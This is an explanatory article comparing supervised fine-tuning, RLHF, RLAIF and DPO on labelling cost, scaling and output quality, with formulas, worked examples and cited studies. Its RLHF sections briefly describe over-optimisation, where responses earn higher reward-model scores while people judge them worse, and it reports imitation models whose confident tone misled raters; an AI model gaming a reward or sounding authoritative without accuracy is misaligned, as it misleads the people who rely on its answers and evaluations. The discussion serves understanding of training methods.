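# Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, RLAIF and DPO compared on human labelling cost, scalability and output quality

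## The four methods and how they fit together

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are methods for turning a language model that predicts text into an assistant that answers requests. Developers apply them during post-training, which follows the long pretraining phase in which the model learns from a very large collection of text. Most pipelines use two or more of these methods, although they are often presented as alternatives. Some of the methods are named for who judges the responses, and others for how training uses those judgements.

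### What a base model lacks

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write a response it draws one token, appends it and predicts again. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

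Here *y*<sub>1</sub> is the first token of the response, *y*<sub>2</sub> the second, and *n* the number of tokens, so each factor depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms: the text so far is a state, the next token is an action, and the model is a policy, which gives each action a probability. "Policy" is the standard term for the model under training when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses. All four methods change the probabilities that the policy assigns.

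A base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained further, continues a request as it would any other text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking the company's base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might continue with gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting what would surround such a line on a web page. InstructGPT, the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, began its answer "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

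A pretrained model often has the knowledge to answer a question before any post-training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name but then drifts to other topics, including a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this kind of training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert estimates that this share had grown to about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, and expects it to keep rising. The "unlocking" account therefore fits light post-training better than the compute-heavy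 post-training of frontier models.

### One prompt through four methods

SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that someone has written or chosen. For the Moon prompt, a person might write four simple sentences about a rocket, two men in puffy suits and a flag. Training raises the probability of that text, token by token, without showing the model any bad answers.

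RLHF uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. Suppose the model, usually one that has already gone through SFT, writes two accounts of the landing, one about the rocket and the suits and one that opens with orbital mechanics. A person marks the first as better. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a single quality score. The policy, which is the model being tuned, then writes new accounts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) or GRPO (group relative policy optimization) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT this way, with SFT first and PPO after it.

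A reward model only approximates human judgement. Past some point in training, responses can score higher even though people would judge them worse, a problem called over-optimisation. Developers limit it with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of this stage.

RLAIF keeps the RLHF procedure but replaces the human labeller with a language model, the AI labeller. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) show the labeller a text and two candidate responses, ask which is better, and record the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2" as its next token. In a variant that needs no reward model, the labeller scores each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning.

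DPO trains directly on the same preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives a loss that raises the probability of the preferred account relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the reference model's. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training.

### Who supplies the signal, and how training uses it

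Sorting the methods by these two questions gives a grid, in which the four names fill only part of the space.

| Source of the signal | Imitation | Scores and reinforcement learning | Direct loss on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | SFT on human-written demonstrations | RLHF | DPO on human labels |
| A language model | SFT on model-written demonstrations | RLAIF | DPO on AI labels |
| An automatic check | SFT on answers that passed the check | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | DPO on a passing and a failing answer |

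RLHF and RLAIF use the same training method but differ in who labels the data. DPO is a different training method that can use labels from humans or from a model, so whether it needs less human work than RLAIF depends on whose labels a given DPO run used. Often they were a model's. Lambert credits Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 with starting the DPO era among open models in late 2023. The dataset behind that breakthrough was UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from a language model, according to the survey of preference datasets in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026).

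The bottom row needs a verifiable reward, which a program computes without preference labels, for example by checking a maths result or running software tests. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rules that checked accuracy and output format, without SFT beforehand. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The Moon prompt has no such reward, because a program can count the words in an answer but can't check whether a six-year-old would follow it.

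The methods are also used in sequence. Lambert describes current post-training as SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO also normally starts from an SFT model. Findings that RLHF or DPO "beats SFT" therefore usually come from comparing SFT alone with SFT plus a further stage, which adds data and compute. Some writers count DPO as a form of RLHF because it optimises the same objective in a different way.

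### Where the responses come from

On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy. Off-policy data come from another source, such as a human writer, another model or an earlier version of the policy. Online training keeps generating and scoring new responses, while offline training uses a dataset fixed in advance.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the online/offline and on-policy/off-policy distinctions overlap but are not the same. SFT on a finished set of demonstrations is offline and off-policy, and RLHF with PPO is online and on-policy. But a developer who keeps requesting new answers from a stronger teacher model is training online on off-policy data. DPO in its original form is offline. In Rafailov and colleagues' outline, the reference model writes both responses in each pair, so the data match the policy at the first update, but the policy moves away from them with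 each update. If the developer reuses somebody else's public pairs, the data are off-policy from the start. A developer can also run DPO in rounds, sampling and labelling new pairs from the latest policy each time, which moves it towards online training.

This distinction determines which mistakes the training can correct. A policy that generates its own Moon answers gets feedback on the errors it makes. A policy trained only on answers from other sources gets no feedback on its own, though those answers may be better than any it could produce.

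### Measuring output quality

Developers can compare these methods by how much people must write or label, how the results change with more data or a more capable model, and how good the responses are. Judgments of response quality depend heavily on the measure used.

The oldest way to measure output quality is to have a panel of people compare two models' responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so 50% means that the two models are equally preferred. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

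People respond to presentation as well as content. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users choose between two anonymous models. After accounting for which model wrote each answer and the other measured features, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by ten ranks or more. It is unclear whether the adjusted ranking is better, because comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that it tracked capability more closely, and a longer answer may be more complete.

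Human panels are slow and expensive, so many studies use an AI judge, a language model that compares finished models' responses. An AI labeller also compares responses, but its verdicts are used for training. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges, including the 2025 models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on 2,205 response pairs that people had compared on five criteria in seven languages. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human verdict 68.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common human label would have scored 66.0%, largely because the annotators often declared ties on safety and truthfulness. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge favoured that model. This matters for RLAIF because, if the labeller and the judge are related models, the policy is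 trained on the same preferences that are later used to grade it.

AI judges are also sensitive to the order of the responses. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner. Depending on the judge, 24% to 53% of verdicts flipped when the summaries changed places. The Compar:IA voters showed no such effect, choosing the first response 49.94% of the time. The common remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues do with their labeller.

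For length, the best-known correction belongs to AlpacaEval, a test that pits a model against a fixed opponent on 805 instructions and averages the judge's probability of preferring the model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\Delta\text{len}/\text{sd}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

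In the formula, *m* is the model, *b* the opponent, Δlen the difference in their response lengths, sd the standard deviation of that difference, and γ<sub>x</sub> the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. Before the correction, one GPT-4 model scored from 22.9% to 64.3% depending only on whether it was prompted to be brief or detailed. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the ranking of models agreed better with human votes (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94).

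Correcting for length matters more for some training methods than for others. Lee and colleagues found that their RLHF and RLAIF policies wrote longer responses than the SFT model, though both still beat it after an adjustment for length. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the models that lost the most ranks after the correction were open models trained with RLHF. Uncorrected win rates are therefore likely to overstate the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT.

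Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with checkable answers, so scoring them doesn't require preference judgements. They suit mathematics and code but are little use for judging an answer to the Moon prompt. Scores also vary even when the set-up stays the same. Lambert cites standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most post-training benchmarks for reasoning models. Training data may also contain the test questions. UltraFeedback overlapped with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a gain on that test after DPO on UltraFeedback may come partly from memorisation.

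All this makes it unsafe to compare win rates from different studies. Even within one study, changing the opponent can change a model's win rate a good deal. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of its comparisons with the GPT-3 of the same size, but 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt. A model's win rate against one opponent also can't be used to calculate its win rate against another. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo judge twenty models, using each in turn as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all twenty rankings.

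Studies also differ in their judges, their prompts and how they handle response length, and often in their base model. A comparison isolates the training method only when all of these are the same for every method, and even then one method may have been tuned more carefully than another.

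## Supervised fine-tuning on written examples

SFT is the same next-token training as pretraining, applied to a much smaller set of texts that someone has chosen. For each demonstration, the developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise a loss, the negative log-probability of the response *y* given the prompt *x*. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define it as a sum over the response's tokens:

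$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\big[\log P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \cdots + \log P_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\big]$$

As before, *n* is the number of tokens in the response. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, because the model has to learn to answer requests rather than to write them.

Suppose the demonstration for the Moon prompt is "They landed safely.", which is four tokens, counting the full stop. The table gives invented probabilities for each token before and after some training.

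| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| landed | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| safely | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole response | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.114 | 2.17 |

More than half of the initial loss comes from "landed", the word the model gave the lowest probability, so training adjusts the model most strongly toward that word. The model predicts "safely" from the demonstration's "They landed", even if it would have written "They flew" itself. Words the writer didn't use lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one, so the loss doesn't distinguish a sensible alternative such as "flew" from a silly one.

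### What a person has to do

The writer of a demonstration has to know the answer, write it out in full at the right level, and match the other writers' style. For a programming request, that means writing a working program. To compare two responses, a person only has to read them and choose one. This can also be slow if facts need checking, but it does not require the ability to write the better response. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) describes expert demonstrations as expensive and slow to collect, and comparisons as possibly easier to obtain but a less direct signal of the desired behaviour.

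For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote both the prompts and the answers for 200 examples. The answers averaged 334 tokens, or roughly 250 words. They kept a uniform tone, often opening with an acknowledgement of the question, and wrote full or partial refusals with reasons for 13 toxic or malicious prompts. They call the work laborious and hard to scale up, but don't report how many hours it took.

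### How far a thousand examples go

LIMA tested how few written examples would be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the responses already existed: 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing instruction dataset. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves.

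Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's RLHF-trained DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-written demonstrations.

Only the Alpaca comparison holds the base model fixed. The commercial systems differed from LIMA in both pretraining and post-training, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 demonstrations can replace RLHF. The headline figures also look better for LIMA because they include ties. LIMA was less dependable than a commercial product, and although it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, it did so for only six of the ten with malicious intent.

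Zhou and colleagues read the result as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the styles and formats it already knows to use in its answers. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. Their smaller experiments with a 7B model were consistent with this. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average helpfulness score by 0.5 points on a six-point scale, and training on varied prompts produced higher scores than training on uniform ones, while increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold brought no gain. However, ChatGPT did the scoring, and good presentation can earn a high helpfulness score on open-ended prompts.

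Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples for a task and found that performance *P* followed a power law in the number of examples *D*:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, the fitted values were *a* = 19.47 and *b* = 7.66, with *P* in per cent. The curve gives about 48% at 1,000 examples and 62% at the full 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by 2<sup>1/7.66</sup>, or about 1.09, so doubling accuracy would take about 200 times as much data. Since accuracy cannot pass 100%, the law can hold only over a limited range. The curve is also much flatter for some tasks. On coding, doubling the data gave the same model a relative gain of only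 3%.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 maths problems and, separately, on LIMA's 1,000 examples. The maths-trained model scored 46.5% on GSM8K, and the LIMA-trained model scored 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same questions using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model 0.24% of the time. An analysis of the wrong answers explains part of this. LIMA's evaluation mainly measured format, and about 100 examples were enough to fix most format errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

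Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what "superficial" means, and the original wording left that open. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supply a definition. They take the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on a task *T* when it can use the model's weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

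*P* is a program, which may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that short programs suffice for many tasks that would be very complex without the pretrained model. No one can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound. For the base model Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) reached 72.2% on GSM8K. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and larger ones barely improved on that.

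Both sides are partly right. A little information brings a good base model most of the way to a target score, but the remaining gap can take much more to close, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in their definition. The "style only" reading looks weak, because solving maths problems is hardly a matter of format. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports interventions on successive training checkpoints that traced part of post-training's effect to the early layers. There, post-training changed how the models used a text when processing a question about it, which changed the quality of their judgements. The hypothesis held for how the models represent a text, but not for the models as a whole.

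### More examples, better examples, or the same ones again

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary with the task and the range of data tested. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports that a quarter of the available training data gave Qwen3 8B most of its gain in extracting shared and conflicting statements from texts. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes training a model to find the right element on a computer screen. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 700,000 instructions, built from recordings of people using software, raised the model's score on one benchmark from 29.8 to 58.2. The extra data included layouts and icons that the model had not seen. Extraction may need less data because the model can mostly do it already.

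Filtering is also less worthwhile when there is very little data. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used records of coding agents at work as demonstrations, going from 500 to 1,000 examples cut the loss by about 12.7%, whereas choosing the best-rated examples instead of a random sample made a difference of less than 1%. With 2,000 examples, the advantage of selection grew to 3.6%. The relevance of examples can matter more than their polish. In the 2024 power-law experiments, each doubling of a dataset whose prompts resembled the instruction-following test gave Llama 3 8B a relative gain of about 6%, compared with 3% for a general dataset.

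Kopiczko and colleagues tested whether repeating examples could replace adding new ones. They trained base models on long worked solutions and fixed the number of training updates at 51,200, so that a run could use many examples once or a few examples many times. Olmo 3 7B averaged 17% on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after one pass over 51,200 examples. After 32 passes over 1,600 examples, it averaged 39%. Much of the difference came from unfinished answers. Models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers within the token limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Too much repetition lowered Qwen3 4B's score, from 29% after eight passes to 12% after 128.

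O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study of customer tasks, because they compared runs by loss on held-out demonstrations. By that measure, 10,000 fresh examples beat repeated passes over 5,000 in all twelve matched comparisons, and they advise stopping at about two passes. In their runs on 5,000 examples, the loss rose after about two passes, but the task score held steady or improved up to eight. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw accuracy rise along with loss, as had Zhou and colleagues in 2023, who picked LIMA's checkpoints by hand instead of by loss. However, general instruction-following got worse with extra passes in about half of O'Neill and colleagues' runs.

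Adding examples also helped in the repetition experiments when the number of passes was held constant. Olmo 3 7B, trained for 16 passes on solutions by Qwen3 8B, averaged 26% with 400 examples and 36% with 1,600. For long reasoning, it therefore seems sensible to repeat a dataset until the model has nearly memorised it before spending money on more examples.

### Demonstrations written by models

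Few of the examples in these recent studies came from human writers. The shift to model-written examples began with Self-Instruct, a 2022 method in which a language model generates new prompts and responses from a small set of seed examples. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used this method for one experiment. They took ten trivia questions with answers from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000. Alpaca and many other open models of 2023 were fine-tuned on outputs from OpenAI's models, and some developers reported that their models performed nearly as well as OpenAI's.

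Gudibande and colleagues tested that claim by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated around 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge and coding, the fine-tuned models did no better than the base model and sometimes did worse. The 13B model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

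ChatGPT's style had transferred almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the imitator 81%, and GPT-4 judged 98% of the imitator's answers to be authoritative in tone. The answers sounded as confident as ChatGPT's but were less factual, and they easily misled raters who didn't check them. Training on the 6,000 trivia questions worked far better, raising the 13B model's score from 20 to 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating one skill was feasible, but that matching ChatGPT on all skills would require either an enormous dataset or a better base model.

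*OpenThoughts* (2025) cites the R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained to reason by SFT alone, using problems with reasoning and answers written by a stronger model. They reached 51% on AIME with no reinforcement learning of their own. Open projects then scaled up the approach. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the OpenThoughts datasets grew from 114,000 examples to 1.2 million, and that a 32B model trained on the million-example version matched DeepSeek's on AIME and a coding benchmark.

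Capability did transfer here, which the 2023 result had seemed to rule out. Several things had changed, and no experiment here separates their effects. The base models were stronger, and the demonstrations spelled out the steps of a solution, whereas ChatGPT conversations often gave only the result. The training also covered a narrower range of tasks, mostly mathematics, code and science, which fits the success of the trivia experiment. The 2023 warning still applies to broad imitation of a much stronger model on a small dataset, and to judging the outcome by how the answers sound.

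The model with the highest benchmark scores is not always the best one to write the demonstrations. OpenThoughts found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B scored lower on the target benchmarks.

The other change is selecting which answers to train on. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes on those that pass. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, built a dataset this way from logic puzzles, keeping about 100,000 answers by Qwen3 8B that a checker had verified. O'Neill and colleagues also had the model revise failed drafts, using an evaluator's explanation of what was wrong, until they passed. People no longer write the responses, though they still decide what counts as passing.

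### What imitation leaves out

The SFT loss has no term for bad responses. Rejection sampling identifies bad responses but discards them, so the model never learns what was wrong with them. Zhang and colleagues offer a variant that adds verified failures to the training data and reverses the sign of the loss on them, which makes the model less likely to produce them. This brings SFT somewhat closer to the preference methods.

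It is less clear how much harm a wrong demonstration does. Kopiczko and colleagues split Qwen3 8B's solutions into those with right and wrong final answers, and trained a separate copy of Olmo 3 7B on each group. After 16 passes over the data, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME and 29.3% on GPQA, while the model trained on right ones scored 37.3% and 23.4%. One explanation they suggest is that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and still contained useful attempts. Filtering by final answer may therefore be less reliable than its popularity suggests, at least for long solutions from a competent teacher model.

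Another limit of SFT is that the model learns to continue the writer's text, but in use it continues its own. If it departs from the demonstrations early on, it must continue from text that none of them covered, and errors can build up. Zhang and colleagues found that this mismatch also affects later training. They compared several versions of the SFT loss, each followed by identical reinforcement learning. The version that gave Qwen3 1.7B its best score after SFT led to its worst score after reinforcement learning.

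Their remedy gives less weight to tokens whose continuation the model would be unlikely to write itself. In one form, the weight on the token at position *t* is

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,n-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{n}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

where *y*<sub><*j*</sub> stands for the tokens before the *j*th, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>β</sub> the model that wrote the demonstration, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 that steadies the product over long responses. On logic puzzles, methods of this kind raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B after reinforcement learning from 13.1% to 38.3%. The formula needs the writer's probabilities, which a human author can't supply, although Zhang and colleagues report that another model can stand in when the originals are missing.

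A more direct approach is to train the model on its own answers. The developer samples answers from the model and keeps the good ones, so the demonstrations are close to what it already tends to produce. These examples become outdated as the model changes, so the developer has to sample again.

Self-generated examples are also relevant to the last limit, which is set by how good the writer is. Gudibande and colleagues describe imitators as roughly bounded by the model they copy, and the repetition experiments show the effect of a weak teacher. At 16 passes, Olmo 3 7B stayed at 21% when the number of examples with solutions from Qwen3 0.6B rose from 400 to 1,600. The same increase with solutions from the 8B teacher added nearly ten points.

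Selection raises that ceiling because the best of many answers is better than the typical one. A model that solves a problem one time in five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup>) of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Fine-tuning on these successes can make correct solutions common without a better writer to supply examples. Problems the model never solves contribute no training examples, and the method works only where a program, another model or a person can tell good answers from bad.

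## RLHF from human comparisons

Unlike imitation, RLHF gives the policy feedback on its own responses. The usefulness of that feedback depends on how well the reward model has learned people's preferences from their comparisons.

### From rankings to scores

For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, most of them sampled from SFT models. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

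The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers remove its final layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, and add one that outputs a single number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

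Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the response the labeller chose, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the other one, and ≻ means "is preferred to". Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the Moon account about the rocket and the suits, and 0.2 to the one about orbital mechanics. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first account and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together instead of further apart, and about 2.7 times as hard.

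The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same prediction as any other pair one point apart. A single score has no meaning on its own, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

A comparison label doesn't record why a person preferred a response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. One model was asked who the South African president was and answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred that answer. The reason could have been accuracy, caution or length, and a reward model can only separate these by training on many other pairs.

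Pairs from one ranking also overlap. In a ranking of nine, the eight comparisons between neighbours already determine the other 28, so the 36 pairs carry much less information than 36 separate judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by using all the pairs from a prompt in the same update, which also took less computation because the reward model had to process each response only once.

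### Training the policy on its own responses

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\rho(y) \,\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The average is taken over prompts and over responses that the policy writes. π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, normally the SFT model, and β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from it. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the first Moon account, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, which cuts the account's reward from 1.2 to 0.9. The average of the log ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

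The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. DPO also builds on this result. If two responses start out equally likely and score 1.2 and 0.2, a β of 1 makes the first 2.7 times as likely as the second, and a β of 0.1 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Rescaling requires the score of every possible response, so developers can't compute this policy directly and instead approximate it by sampling.

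PPO samples a response, scores it, and compares the score with the one predicted by a separate model, the critic. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. PPO also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move a probability far from its value under the policy that produced the sample. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four responses scoring 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 get advantages of about 1.70, −0.24, −0.73 and −0.73. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) compared the two algorithms on a 9-billion-parameter model and found little difference in performance. With the same 32B reward model and four samples per prompt, PPO raised the average score on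 five benchmarks from 50.7 after SFT to 53.5, and GRPO raised it to 53.6. GRPO moved further from the SFT model and lengthened the responses more.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

InstructGPT used three datasets, built from prompts that customers had submitted to OpenAI and prompts that labellers wrote. About 13,000 prompts had written demonstrations for SFT, about 33,000 had rankings for the reward model, and the last 31,000 had no human labels and were used only for PPO.

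At 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, 33,000 prompts yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Training a reward model on these pairs saves even more labelling, because the model can then score any number of new responses. The amount of reinforcement learning therefore no longer depends on how many labels people produce. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns only from the text of the demonstrations.

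OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them partly for how well they spotted harmful responses in a screening test. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, so the labels reflect OpenAI's preferences as well as the contractors'.

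Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. That comparison overstates the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT had also gone through SFT and GPT-3 had not. The 175B InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a 175B model trained with SFT but not RLHF. This isolates the effect of the later stages better, though those stages also used extra human judgements on 33,000 prompts. RLHF still needed far less compute than pretraining. Training the largest model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for SFT alone and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

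A year later, Meta collected far more comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons by Meta's own annotators, and 2,919,326 including public datasets. Over a million of the public ones came from Stack Exchange. For each of Meta's own comparisons, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different versions of the model, and rated the chosen one "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The conversations averaged 3.9 turns.

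Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, about one for every 51 comparisons. Its researchers had checked 180 examples by hand and found that the SFT model's responses were often as good as those its annotators wrote. At that point, paying people to write more answers adds little, but it is still useful to have them compare answers. Meta first used the reward model for rejection sampling and added PPO only for the last version.

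### More comparisons, more prompts and larger models

RLHF uses two kinds of data that scale differently: labelled comparisons, which improve the reward model, and unlabelled prompts, which provide more inputs for training the policy.

For comparisons, the early evidence points to slow, steady gains. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fits a formula to the accuracy with which reward models of *P* parameters, trained on *D* comparisons, predict human choices about helpfulness:

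$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^{4}}$$

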